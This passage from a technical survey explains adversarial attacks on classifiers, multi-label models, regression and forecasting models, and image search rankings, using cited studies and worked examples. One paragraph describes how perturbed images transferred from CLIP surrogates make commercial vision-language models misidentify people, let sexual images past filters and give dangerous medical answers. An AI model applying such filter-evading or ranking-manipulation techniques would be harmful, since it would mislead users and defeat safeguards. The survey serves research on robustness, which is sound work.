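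The method for sampling the regions also has a problem. Each sample starts as random noise, and gradient steps change it until the network classifies it with high confidence. Noise already varies in every direction, so if a small change is enough to make the network confident, the samples will look high-dimensional too. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect the network's sensitivity to small changes, which is the weakness it is supposed to explain.

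Wang attributes part of a network's vulnerability to its last layer, which usually scores each class by a dot product between the picture's features and a vector for that class. Wang replaced this layer with one that measures the distance to a central point for each class. Under a very small attack, the accuracy of the usual network collapsed while that of the distance-based one stayed high, although neither had adversarial training. Wang argues that this is because features are nearly at right angles to most class vectors, so the dot products are small and a given change in the features is large in comparison. That explanation seems incomplete, because a label depends on the gap between two scores, and choosing the nearest central point also gives a flat boundary between any two classes, as dot products do. The difference in accuracy may come from the features each network learns.

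### Top-k and ordered lists

Many systems show or use the k most likely classes, and an attack that changes only the first may have little effect on them. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. With enough iterations, it gave every picture the chosen wrong label, but the correct label stayed in the top five for 87% of them and had an average rank of 2.6. After a ten-step PGD attack on cross-entropy, the correct label was in the top five for only 6.7% of pictures and had an average rank of 306.5, though the perturbations were much larger. Once the target is in first place, the Carlini-Wagner loss can't be improved further, while optimizing cross-entropy keeps pushing the correct class down.

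To remove the correct class from the top k, an attacker has to push it below k other classes. In the dog example, this means closing a gap of 0.8 to get it out of first place and 3.0 to get it out of the top two.

An ordered top-k attack asks for more, namely k chosen classes in a chosen order. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, give an example with five classes and the target order 2, 3, 1. The attack succeeds if

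z_2 > z_3, z_3 > z_1, z_1 > z_4 and z_1 > z_5.

With C classes there are C − 1 such inequalities, whatever the value of k, so an ordinary targeted attack with 1,000 classes already has 999. But a longer chain indirectly fixes the order of many more pairs of classes. A single target fixes the order of 999 pairs, while an ordered top 20 fixes 19,790, made up of 190 among the targets and 19,600 between a target and a non-target class. A longer chain also gives the attacker more goals to choose from. A picture has 999 possible wrong labels but about 985 trillion possible ordered lists of five wrong labels.

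Pushing chosen classes to the top of a classifier's scores is almost a ranking attack. The classes are the items and the picture is the query, so perturbing the picture changes every score at once, as in the query attacks of the previous section. Classes with low initial scores are hard to promote, like items far down a list. In Zhang and Wu's experiments, a short run of an extended Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 93% of pictures when the targets were the five wrong classes that ResNet-50 had originally scored highest, and on 13% when they were the five lowest-scoring classes.

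Paniagua and colleagues point out a flaw in that attack, which adds up a penalty for each target that ranks too low. Suppose the target order is again 2, 3, 1 and the current order is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The targets are already in the right order, and the attacker mainly has to move class 4 below them. The penalty pushes class 4 down and all three targets up with the same weight, but nothing in it keeps the targets in order, so the next step may put class 1 first.

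QuadAttacK avoids this by treating the inequalities as strict requirements. In most image classifiers the last layer is linear, so the inequalities are linear in its input features, and standard optimisation software can find the closest features that satisfy them all. The attack takes one gradient step to move the image's features towards that solution, then repeats the process. With 60 steps on ResNet-50, it succeeded for 99.8% of ordered top-10 goals, 94.0% of top-15 goals and 25.5% of top-20 goals, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 to 7.7. On DenseNet-121, it succeeded for 91.8% of top-20 goals, so the difficulty of the attack does not depend only on the length of the list.

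### Several labels at once

A multi-label classifier can give one photograph the labels "person", "dog" and "sofa" at once. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label and typically reports those above 0.5. With 20 labels, there are 1,048,575 possible wrong outputs for a photograph, compared with 19 for an ordinary classifier that picks one of 20 classes.

*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines a targeted attack by two sets of labels, A to flip and B to leave unchanged. For example, a spammer might hide the label "advertisement" but keep "scenery", so that the picture still reaches people who like landscapes. Each label in either set adds one constraint. The paper's main method sums a Carlini-Wagner penalty over the constraints that do not yet hold.

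One test of the attack used a network that recognises 20 kinds of object. To flip two labels and keep the other 18, the attack changed pixels by about 2.4 on a scale of 0 to 255 (root mean square over the picture), and it failed to flip 5% of the labels it targeted. When the goal was to flip all 20, the change rose to 9.2 and the attack failed on 55% of the labels. On a second dataset, the change rose by a similar amount but the attack failed on only 5%. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, failed to flip at least 90% of the labels in each of these tests.

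Song and colleagues also tried an attack that only puts the labels in a desired order. To remove "person", the attack lowered that label's score below the scores of the other correct labels and then stopped, after a change of just 0.14. The result was nearly perfect by ranking measures, but the score was still above 0.5 in 98 of 100 pictures, so the classifier still reported a person. Whether such an attack succeeds therefore depends on whether the scores are used to rank the labels or to select a set of them.

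Some systems instead return a fixed number of labels, the k with the highest scores. *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) gives a loss for each of two attacks on such systems, and each loss reaches zero when its attack succeeds. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for dog, 0.8 for person, 0.6 for chair, 0.5 for sofa and 0.2 for car, that dog and person are correct, and that k is 2. To remove both correct labels from the output, the attacker reduces the highest correct score minus the score in place k + 1, here 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. To make the system return sofa and car, the attacker reduces the sum of the top two scores minus the sum of the two targets' scores, here 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0.

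Two other goals apply only to multi-label classifiers. *LESSON* (2024) describes research on attacks that hide every label, leaving an empty output that a single-label classifier can never give. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) tests nine algorithms for the opposite goal, making a classifier report many labels at once.

In multi-label classification, the labels are not independent, so an attack on one may change others. Contradictory labels, such as "sheep" without "animal", can also reveal an attack. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) adds the relations between labels to the attacker's constraints. Extra constraints make an attack harder to compute, but the paper's attacks escaped detection, unlike attacks that ignored the relations.

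### What a wrong label costs

Robust accuracy counts all wrong labels equally. Athalye and colleagues say that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may hardly matter, so for the 1,000-class data they used targeted attacks with random targets. Paniagua and colleagues describe a more serious case, a hypothetical tool that sorts medical images into seven levels of cancer risk so that doctors can treat the most urgent patients first. An attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment gains little by changing the label from "very high" to "extremely high", but robust accuracy still counts this change as an error.

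Suppose two such tools each face attacks on 100 scans. The first mislabels 40 scans by one level each, and the second mislabels 20 by four levels each, such as "minimal" instead of "very high". The second has higher robust accuracy, 80% against 60%, but its errors total 80 levels, compared with 40 for the first. If harm grows with the number of levels, the second tool is more dangerous. AutoAttack would not reveal this, because it counts any wrong label as a success. An evaluator would have to run targeted attacks that aim for the most harmful mistakes and weight each success by its harm.

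Recent attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text, are also mainly concerned with the harm a mistake can cause. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, among the leading models of early 2026, without access to their parameters. As surrogates, they used several public versions of CLIP, a network that maps pictures and text to points in a common space, and ran plain PGD on them. The perturbation makes the surrogates treat one picture as another, and the effect often carries over to the commercial models. In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or to get sexual images past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

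These attacks resemble a targeted attack on a label, except that the attacker can choose anything a picture might show as the target. The model still follows its rules, but it responds to what the attacker made it detect in the picture, so training it to refuse harmful requests does not help. In the paper's examples, a user receives the answer that a drug known to cause birth defects is generally safe in pregnancy, and a shopping assistant recommends the attacker's watch over two others.

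The harm can also depend on the answer's context. In one example, the user sees a headline saying that a famous billionaire has died, while the perturbation makes Grok interpret the image as a photograph of Elon Musk. When asked who died, Grok can check the news and does not confirm the rumour. When asked only "who is it?", it answers "Elon Musk", which is correct for such a photograph but, below the headline, implies that Musk is dead.

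## Attacks on numerical predictions

A regression model's output has to respond to its input, so a change in the output is not enough to show that an attack succeeded. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* defines success, in principle, as a change in the prediction beyond the change in the true value. Suppose an attacker adds one square metre to the floor area in a house listing. If a house of that size would be worth £3,000 more but the estimate rises by £30,000, the excess is £27,000.

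Evaluators rarely know how the true value changes with each input, so most assume that it stays constant within the budget. This is not strictly true but does little harm when the budget is small.

### Definitions of success

Studies of regression use four main goals. In the table, f is the model, y is the true value and t is the tolerance.

| Goal | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs besides the model |
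|---|---|---|
| Largest error | Moves f(x + δ) as far as possible from y, within the budget | The true value, or a stand-in for it |
| Minimum shift | Finds the smallest δ that moves the output by t | A tolerance |
| Chosen direction | Makes f(x + δ) as high or as low as possible, within the budget | Knowledge of which direction pays |
| Chosen value or interval | Brings f(x + δ) to a target value, or between two bounds L and U | The target |

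Aiming for an interval is closest to a targeted attack on a label, because any value between the bounds counts as success. *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index* attacks a network that estimates body mass index from a photograph of a face, and looks for the smallest perturbation that puts the estimate in a chosen range. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) calls an attack semi-targeted if the attacker sets only lower and upper bounds for the forecast.

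The same attack can succeed under one definition and fail under another. Suppose a house is worth £520,000 and the model's estimate is £500,000. An attack that raises the estimate to £540,000 has shifted it by £40,000, which counts as a success if the tolerance is £20,000. But the attack has not increased the error, which is still £20,000.

### The gradient of the squared error

An attacker who wants the largest error usually maximises its square, L(δ) = (f(x + δ) − y)². The chain rule gives

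∇L(δ) = 2 · (f(x + δ) − y) · ∇f(x + δ),

which is twice the current error times the model's own gradient. The error is a single number, so it affects only the length of this gradient and its sign. For the house above, the error is −£20,000, so an attack that climbs L moves against ∇f and lowers the estimate. A one-step attack always pushes a prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong.

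Pushing an estimate further in the direction of its existing error is the best choice for a linear model. If the estimate is £20,000 too low and the attacker can move it by £70,000 either way, lowering it produces an error of £90,000, while raising it produces an error of only £50,000. This choice may be wrong for a nonlinear model. Suppose the attacker could lower the same estimate by at most £70,000 but raise it by £200,000. Raising it would produce an error of £180,000, but PGD from the unaltered input would start by lowering the estimate and probably never find the upward attack. The remedy is to run the attack once in each direction and keep the larger error.

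Often the attacker does not know y. For example, Balda and colleagues attacked a network that colours black-and-white photographs, where the true colours are generally unknown. The attacker can use the model's own prediction, f(x), instead, assuming it is roughly right. But the error is then zero at δ = 0, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero. The fast gradient sign method therefore makes no change, and PGD stays at the unaltered input however many rounds it runs.

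An attack that tries to move the prediction away from f(x) can start from a random point within the budget, where the prediction already differs slightly from f(x). If the model has a single output, the random start only decides by chance whether the prediction goes up or down, so maximising or minimising f directly is simpler. If it has several outputs, the attacker can instead replace the model with a linear approximation and solve for the best direction.

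### Carlini-Wagner with a tolerance

The Carlini-Wagner attack needs only one change to work on a number. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, attacked models that use electrical brain signals to estimate how drowsy a driver is or how fast a person will react. They looked for the smallest perturbation that raises the output by at least t, by minimising

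‖δ‖₂ + c · max(f(x) + t − f(x + δ), 0).

The second term replaces the margin between logits. It shrinks as the output rises and reaches zero once the output has moved by t, after which the loss depends only on the size of the perturbation. The term compares the output with f(x) + t rather than f(x), so its gradient does not vanish at the start. The attack lowers the weight c after a success, raises it after a failure, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

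Meng and colleagues used recordings from 15 drivers and from 17 people in a reaction test. They attacked linear models and small neural networks, with t set to 0.2. They trained some models on one person's data and tested them on new data from the same person, and they tested others on a person whose data was not used in training. The attack succeeded on nearly 100% of inputs. An iterated version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded almost as often but used larger perturbations, for example 1.34 compared with 0.40 for the network that estimated drowsiness in unseen drivers. Random noise about as large as the larger of the two perturbations never succeeded.

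The attack looks more damaging when judged by its success rate than by the change in error. It succeeded every time against that same network, but raised the root mean squared error by only about 30%, from 0.212 to 0.275. The tolerance of 0.2 was smaller than the network's error on unaltered inputs.

The direction of the attack also matters. Meng and colleagues point out that the dangerous attack makes a drowsy driver look alert, so the system fails to suggest a break. Their experiments raised the drowsiness estimates, which would at worst cause unnecessary breaks, but reversing the signs in the same loss function lowers the estimates instead.

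### Several outputs and the Jacobian

When a model returns several numbers, its slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, J, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A small perturbation δ changes the outputs by about Jδ. Suppose a model forecasts the profits of two companies from two inputs. Raising the first input by 1 raises the forecasts by 2 and 1, and raising the second by 1 raises them by 1 and 2. The rows of J are then (2, 1) and (1, 2).

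An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 looks for the δ of that length that makes Jδ longest. This δ points along the top singular vector of J, the input direction that J stretches most, which here is the diagonal. The perturbation (0.071, 0.071) raises both forecasts by 0.212, a combined change of length 0.3. Along the other diagonal, the perturbation (0.071, −0.071) produces a combined change of length only 0.1, because the two effects partly cancel.

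A random start leads to the same result. For a linear model, the gradient of the squared change is 2JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. At the starting point (0.01, 0), this gradient points along (5, 4), which is close to the diagonal, and further steps bring the perturbation closer to it.

The best direction depends on the norm. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker puts the whole change on the input whose column in J is longest, which in a greyscale picture means changing a single pixel. Under an ℓ∞ limit, finding the best direction is the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier. Even storing J can be impractical. Balda and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. For colour pictures of 680 by 480 pixels, its Jacobian has about 800 billion entries. Attacks that start from a random point avoid storing J because they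 never need the whole matrix.

In their tests, the colouring network was very sensitive to attack. Taking many small steps instead of one large one cut the quality of its output by more than 10 decibels, which means the mean squared error grew at least tenfold. Autoencoders were more robust. One that reconstructed small photographs withstood changes to a single pixel, but its output became much worse when the attack changed 100 pixels, about a tenth of the picture.

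Under the linear approximation, δ and −δ change the outputs by the same amount, so Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, try both and keep the one that moves the prediction further from the true value. In one of their tests on tabular data, a network estimated the age of abalone, a shellfish, from body measurements. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 on standardised inputs moved its predictions by 0.72 on average, and the average error rose by the same amount, from 1.68 to 2.40. Random noise of the same size moved the predictions by 0.05 but left the average error at 1.68, presumably because about half of those shifts brought the estimate closer to the true age.

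Another network refined the estimated flight times of aircraft. An attack of size 0.2 multiplied its average error by 3.5, while random noise raised it by 16%. Gupta and colleagues can also exclude inputs where any change would be easy to notice, such as the airline. On the flight data, attacking only some of the inputs moved the predictions as far as attacking all of them.

For a linear model, J is the same everywhere, so the same perturbation is the best attack on every input. Choi and Alfeld, in *Theoretical Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Reduced-Rank Regression*, examine a common way of simplifying such models by limiting the rank of the coefficient matrix. The limit makes the outputs depend on a few shared factors, such as the weather and social trends that affect two food companies at once. They prove that if the attacker has an ℓ2 budget and all errors count equally, the limit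 does not change the worst-case damage, because it removes the weakest singular directions and keeps the strongest, which the attacker uses.

That step holds when the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. Otherwise, the fitted model keeps the directions that explain most of the variation in the data, so it may drop an input that has a large coefficient but varies little. This may also remove the attacker's best direction. Choi and Alfeld themselves show that the result does not extend to cases where some outputs matter more than others, such as when a client has large holdings in certain companies.

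An attacker may also want to change one output without changing another. *Does Knowing More Make You Easier to Trick?* (Choi, 2025) proposes a study of this attack on linear models. In the two-company example, an attacker who ignores the second forecast can raise the first by 0.224. An attacker who holds the second forecast fixed has to use a perturbation along (2, −1), which raises the first by only 0.134. This restriction weakens the attack more when the two outputs follow each other more closely.

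### A minimum deviation for steering angles

*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) attacks models that predict a car's steering angle from a picture of the road. It counts an attack as successful if the predicted angle deviates by at least θ in either direction, with θ set to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The attack uses a network trained to turn photographs of sunny roads into foggy ones. No norm limits the change, but a person must be able to steer the same way in both pictures.

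The training loss gives a weight of 0.8 to producing convincing fog and a weight of 0.2 to

θ − |f(foggy picture) − f(clear picture)|.

Fog made with this loss changed the predicted steering angle by an average of 1.09 radians for one model and 0.76 radians for another, compared with fog from a network trained without the loss. The standard deviations were 0.9 and 0.7 radians, so the effect varied greatly between pictures. Ten people compared the fog with photographs of real fog, and on average slightly under half found it realistic enough.

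Unlike the loss of Meng and colleagues, this one has no floor at zero, so pushing the angle further keeps lowering the loss even after the deviation has passed θ. θ is therefore a constant that has no effect on the gradient. Machiraju and Balasubramanian nevertheless report that θ = 0 ruined the pictures and that θ = 1 took longer to train than θ = 0.5. If they trained with the loss as written, those differences must come from something else, such as chance or the point at which they stopped training. If the loss were max(θ − deviation, 0), the choice of θ would affect the gradient.

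### Forecasts

A forecasting model takes a window of recent values, such as the last 96 hourly readings of electricity demand, and predicts the next ones. To cause the largest error, an attacker needs to know the true values, which lie in the future. Researchers can look them up in a test set, but a real attacker has to guess them, substitute the model's own forecast or choose a different goal.

Some attackers choose whether to push a forecast up or down. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes a method by Jiao and colleagues that trains one classifier to predict whether an input is worth attacking and another to predict which direction to use. The attack then follows the gradient of the forecast itself, which is not zero at the start.

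Others choose a whole target sequence. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the misclassification term in the Carlini-Wagner attack with the mean squared distance between the forecast and the target. It also adds a loss that compares the frequencies in the two sequences, because forecasting models tend to learn slow trends and neglect rapid changes. The target was the true future series raised by 10%. The table shows the average distance, in normalised units, between this target and the forecast from PatchTST, a transformer-based forecaster, on two of the paper's six datasets.

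| Attack | Weather | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.216 | 0.420 |
| PGD | 0.125 | 0.357 |
| Adapted Carlini-Wagner | 0.093 | 0.349 |
| The same with the frequency loss | 0.086 | 0.340 |

The attacks clearly steer the forecast, much more on one dataset than on the other. It is less clear how much harm they do, because the target is so close to the true value. Suppose the true value is 100, the target is 110 and the original forecast is 130. An attack that lowers the forecast to 115 moves it towards the target, but also halves its error. A target that does not depend on the true future value would be a better test, and a real attacker could use it.

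Forecasting windows also overlap. With a window of three hours, the reading for 10 o'clock appears in the windows 8–10, 9–11 and 10–12. An attack that treats each window separately might raise that reading in the first window and lower it in the second, which nobody could do to a real series. Su and colleagues instead give each reading one perturbation that all windows share, and choose it by combining the gradients from every window that contains the reading. With this restriction, their attack outperformed earlier ones on three datasets and four models. Success rates from attacks without the restriction probably overstate the danger to real systems.

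Combining gradients this way requires windows that include later readings, so the method seems better suited to falsifying a stored series than to altering live sensor readings. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who works in real time and can store only a limited amount of past data. The attack targets time steps when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. It raised the prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42 while altering fewer than 10% of the steps.

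### Paths, poses and probabilities

When a model outputs several numbers, their errors have to be combined into one measure, and the choice of measure can determine whether an attack counts as successful. Suppose a model predicts a car's next five positions, and an attack moves only the last one, by 5 metres. The average displacement is 1 metre and the final displacement is 5 metres. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the attack succeeds if judged by final displacement but fails if judged by the average. Neither measure distinguishes a shift along the lane from a shift into the next lane, although the shift into the next lane may matter far more to the car behind.

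In *Adversarial Interaction Attack*, Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) tried to control an entire output sequence. Their models receive one person's movements, recorded as the positions of 15 joints, and predict how a second person should respond. In one example, a slightly altered handshake makes the model respond with a punch. The attack succeeds if the distance between the predicted and target poses, summed over all time steps, is below a tolerance κ. A second term in the loss keeps the altered movement smooth, because a joint that jumps between frames would reveal the attack.

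Koren and colleagues changed only the depth coordinate, which runs from 0 to about 7.8. On one network, a budget of 0.225 to 0.3 was enough to produce almost any target sequence. A second network needed 0.375 to 0.45, or about 5% to 6% of the range.

Some models predict a probability distribution instead of a single value, and an attacker can target any statistic of that distribution. Suppose a grid operator's model predicts normally distributed demand with a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 10. The operator prepares for the 95th percentile, which is about 116 megawatts. An attack that halves the standard deviation lowers this level to about 108, so the operator holds only half the intended reserve above the mean. A test that measures only the error in the mean would not detect the attack, because the mean has not changed.

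The attacker writes the statistic as a function of the model's outputs, here the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, and uses its gradient to change the input. If the model forecasts by drawing random samples, the attacker can often hold the random draws fixed, so that each sample varies smoothly with the input, and average the gradient over many samples.

### How the tolerance affects the success rate

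In the linear house-price model, an attack with a budget of 0.1 can move every estimate by £70,000, so its success rate is 100% for any tolerance up to £70,000 and 0% for any tolerance above that. In a deep network, the same budget can move some estimates further than others, so the success rate falls more gradually as the tolerance rises. The choice of tolerance can still make the same attack look strong or weak.

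Koren and colleagues showed 82 people the outputs of attacks with six different budgets, and asked for the smallest budget at which the figure was recognisably performing the target action. For a kick, 71 of them chose a budget of 0.15, at which the output was still 93 units from the target. Reducing that distance to 47 took a budget of 0.375, so halving the tolerance would have required a perturbation two and a half times as large. The judges agreed less about other actions, and only 44 chose the same budget for a handshake. The resulting tolerances ranged from 23 for a push to 93 for the kick.

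Asking people works for actions they can recognise, but a price or a drowsiness score needs an error tolerance based on how people will use it. Gupta and colleagues mention work on driving models by Deng and colleagues, who set the threshold by the range of error that is acceptable on the road.

Meng and colleagues define a successful attack relative to the true value, but they count successes relative to the original prediction. Their counting method is safer because it excludes errors the model was already making. One of their models had a root mean squared error of 0.243. If its errors were normally distributed around zero, about a fifth of its predictions would be at least 0.2 too high before any attack, and would count as successful attacks if measured from the true value.

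*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* points out that an attack can miss its target and still make a forecast far less accurate. An evaluator who reports only the attacker's success rate would call the forecasting model robust, so the paper proposes a score that accounts for both the attacker's goal and the loss of accuracy.

Reporting results for a range of tolerances avoids relying on a single choice. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) does this for models that describe pictures. Its main experiments count an attack as successful if the descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture have a similarity above 0.5. An appendix varies this threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 for 19 models, and separately defines the average similarity, which needs no threshold. Studies of regression could plot the success rate against t in the same way. If they measure errors from the true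 value, a second curve for unaltered inputs would show how many of the apparent successes are the model's ordinary mistakes.

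## Attacks on image search rankings

An image search engine turns each picture into a point, often with several hundred coordinates, and ranks candidate pictures by their points' distance from the query's point. Training places the points for pictures of similar things close together, and an attacker moves a picture's point by altering the picture.

Suppose four products lie at distances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 from a shopper's query, and the seller of the last one alters its photo. If the change reduces the distance from 0.9 to 0.85, the product still ranks fourth, so the gradient of its rank is zero and PGD cannot use it to improve the photo further.

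### Turning ranks into inequalities

Developers of image search models face the same problem in training, and many solve it with the triplet loss. It takes a query q, a picture p that should rank high for that query and a picture n that should rank lower:

max(0, β + d(q, p) − d(q, n)).

The loss is zero once p is closer to the query than n by at least β, a fixed training margin. Until then, it falls steadily as p moves closer or n moves away. A function like this, flat on one side and sloping on the other, is called a hinge.

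Zhou and colleagues turned the triplet loss into an attack by dropping β, replacing p with the attacker's item c, and summing the terms over every rival x. For the product in fourth place, the loss is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1. Moving the product to a distance of 0.85 lowers the loss to 0.95, even though its rank has not changed. At 0.7 the product has passed one rival, whose term is now zero, and the loss is 0.6.

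This sum is the loss for raising c, and swapping the two distances gives the loss for lowering it. In either case, the attacker can alter c and sum the loss over a set of queries, or alter q and sum it over a set of candidates, which makes four attacks.

When an attacker alters one candidate and targets only one query, the rivals' distances stay fixed, so every term has the same gradient direction and the attack pulls c's point towards q. The hinges matter more with several queries, because each query then pulls c with a strength proportional to the number of rivals still ahead. If c ranks 500th for one query and 20th for another, the first pulls about 26 times as hard.

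### Keeping the rest of the list plausible

A shopper would notice if a query attack filled the results with unrelated goods, so Zhou and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

attack loss for the chosen items + ξ · raising loss for the top five other items.

The second part keeps the five best results that are not under attack near the top of the list. The constant ξ sets the weight of this part relative to the attacker's main goal.

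The table shows the trade-off for handwritten digits, with one chosen item and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Positions are percentages of the list's length, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom. Before the attack, the item to be raised was at 50% on average and the item to be lowered at 0.5%.

| ξ | Raising: chosen item | Raising: the five others | Lowering: chosen item | Lowering: the five others |
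|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 33.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 55.5% | 35.6% |
| 100 | 14.1% | 0.6% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 37.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Lowering an item's rank without disturbing the others is the harder task, because the chosen item and the five others all start near the query. Moving the query away from one usually moves it away from all of them. An attacker who only wants to sabotage the search can set ξ to zero and ignore the effect on the other items.

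### The four attacks compared

Zhou and colleagues tested the attacks on small greyscale pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST and on eBay product photos from Stanford Online Products. The table gives average positions after attacks with one target and with ten. The targets are queries when the attacker alters a candidate, and candidates when the attacker alters the query. The budget was 0.1 for the clothing pictures and 0.01 for the product photos.

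| Attack | Before | Clothes, 1 target | Clothes, 10 targets | Products, 1 target | Products, 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a candidate by altering it | 50% | 3.7% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Lower a candidate by altering it | 1.9% | 87.2% | 86.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Raise candidates by altering the query | 50% | 7.1% | 32.5% | 4.8% | 25.8% |
| Lower candidates by altering the query | 0.5% | 10.9% | 6.0% | 54.9% | 21.9% |

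Three of the attacks get much harder with ten targets. Raising a candidate for ten random queries means moving one point close to ten scattered points, and raising ten random candidates means moving the query close to all of them. Lowering a candidate by altering it hardly gets harder, probably because the paper draws the queries from those closest to the candidate. These queries lie close together, so a single move can take the candidate away from all of them.

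The query attacks look weaker partly because they include the plausibility term, with ξ set to 1 for raising and 100 for lowering. The bottom two rows therefore reflect different trade-offs between attack strength and plausibility, and comparing them reveals little about whether raising or lowering is easier.

Percentages can also make an attack look more useful than it is. The clothes list has 10,000 pictures, so an item at 3.7% is in about 370th place, where few shoppers would see it. In a list of tens of thousands, even an item whose position rounds to 0.0% may have a dozen or more rivals ahead of it. An average percentage also doesn't show how often the attack reaches the top ten, which matters to a seller who needs to be on the first page.

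Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on harder datasets were easier to attack, and they suspect that commercial systems are even more vulnerable. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty. The product photos are also larger and in colour, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter many more pixel values, and the researchers used different networks for the two datasets.

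A single perturbation can work on many images. On the handwritten digits, Zhou and colleagues computed one that raised candidates from 50% of the way down the ranking to 18.1% on average, and to 18.5% for images not used to compute it. Perturbations computed separately for each image raised candidates to 2.1%.

### One picture for thousands of queries

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) tested searches that match text with pictures. It altered one picture using 100 random captions as queries, and the result was the top match for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. The earlier drop in success from one query to ten had suggested that no single picture could rank first for thousands. Some ordinary pictures, called hubs, also come up for many unrelated queries, but the most common natural hub in the same test ranked first for only 102 captions.

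The difference probably comes from where the network places queries and candidates. Networks that map text and pictures to points in a common space often keep the two in separate regions, so even the right picture is some way from its caption. Suppose every caption has a similarity of 0.3 with its own picture and at least 0.5 with the average of all captions. A picture placed at that average then ranks above the right picture for every query. When queries and candidates are both photographs, a good match is usually very close to the query, and one point cannot be that close to thousands of scattered queries.

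The attacker does not need to control what people search for. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) distinguishes universal hubs, which rank high for almost any query, from hubs confined to one subject. A spammer might want a universal hub, while a seller of running shoes could use a single-subject hub to appear in every search about running without drawing attention by appearing in unrelated searches.

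### Changing the order of chosen items

Some attackers care more about the relative order of certain items than about how high they rank. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how to alter a query image so that k chosen items appear in a chosen order, such as A, E, D, C, B instead of A, B, C, D, E. All five stay near the top, so the list looks normal, but the new order can affect sales because clicks depend on position. A dishonest trader could publish altered product photos on web pages and wait for shoppers to search with them.

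An order of k items contains k(k − 1)/2 pairwise inequalities, which is 10 for five items, 45 for ten and 300 for 25. The loss has a hinge term for every pair, although the inequalities between neighbours would be enough to define the order, so an item far from its intended place adds to several terms. The attack also includes the raising loss from the earlier paper, again multiplied by a constant ξ, to keep the chosen items near the top.

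Some orders are impossible. Zhou and colleagues give the example of three candidates that lie one after another on a straight line. Put c₁, c₂ and c₃ at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the query at (u, v). The squared distances are

u² + v², (u − 1)² + v² and (u − 2)² + v².

Because v² appears in all three, moving the query away from the line does not affect the order. For c₁ to come before c₂, u must be below 0.5, and for c₃ to come before c₂, u must be above 1.5. No query can satisfy both, so the middle candidate, c₂, can never come last, which rules out the orders c₁, c₃, c₂ and c₃, c₁, c₂.

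The closest an attacker can get to the target order c₁, c₃, c₂ is c₁, c₂, c₃, which has two of the three pairs in the right order. A success rate would count this as a failure, just like an attack that gets every pair wrong. Zhou and colleagues instead report Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. In this example, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. τ ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero before any attack if the target order is random.

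Three points rarely lie exactly on a line in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but lying close to one restricts their possible orders nearly as much. If c₂ moves to (1, 0.1), the order c₁, c₃, c₂ becomes possible, but only for a query about 5 units from the line, five times the spacing between neighbouring candidates. In a real database, a query that far away would probably be closer to many other items, which would push the three down the list.

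The experiments show this trade-off. One attack on the product photos, with five items and a budget of 4/255, left out the term that keeps items near the top. It put 97% of pairs in the right order, but the items' average position fell from third to about 975th. With ξ at 1,000, the average position was about sixth, but only 72% of pairs were in the right order. The first result has a nearly perfect τ but is useless to a trader, so τ means little unless the items' positions are reported with it.

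Longer orders are harder to impose. On the clothes pictures, an attack with a budget of 16/255 put 80% of pairs in the intended order for five items, 70% for ten and 57% for 25. Chance alone gives 50%. τ counts a swap between first and second place as much as one between 24th and 25th, although the first swap probably affects sales far more. In a later experiment, the same researchers attacked a commercial shopping service that returned only ranked lists.

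### Any wrong result

One simple goal for an attacker with no particular item to promote is to move an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. The attacker doesn't need to know about the other images in the database, but has to start the search from a random point, as in attacks on regression models that use the original prediction as the reference.

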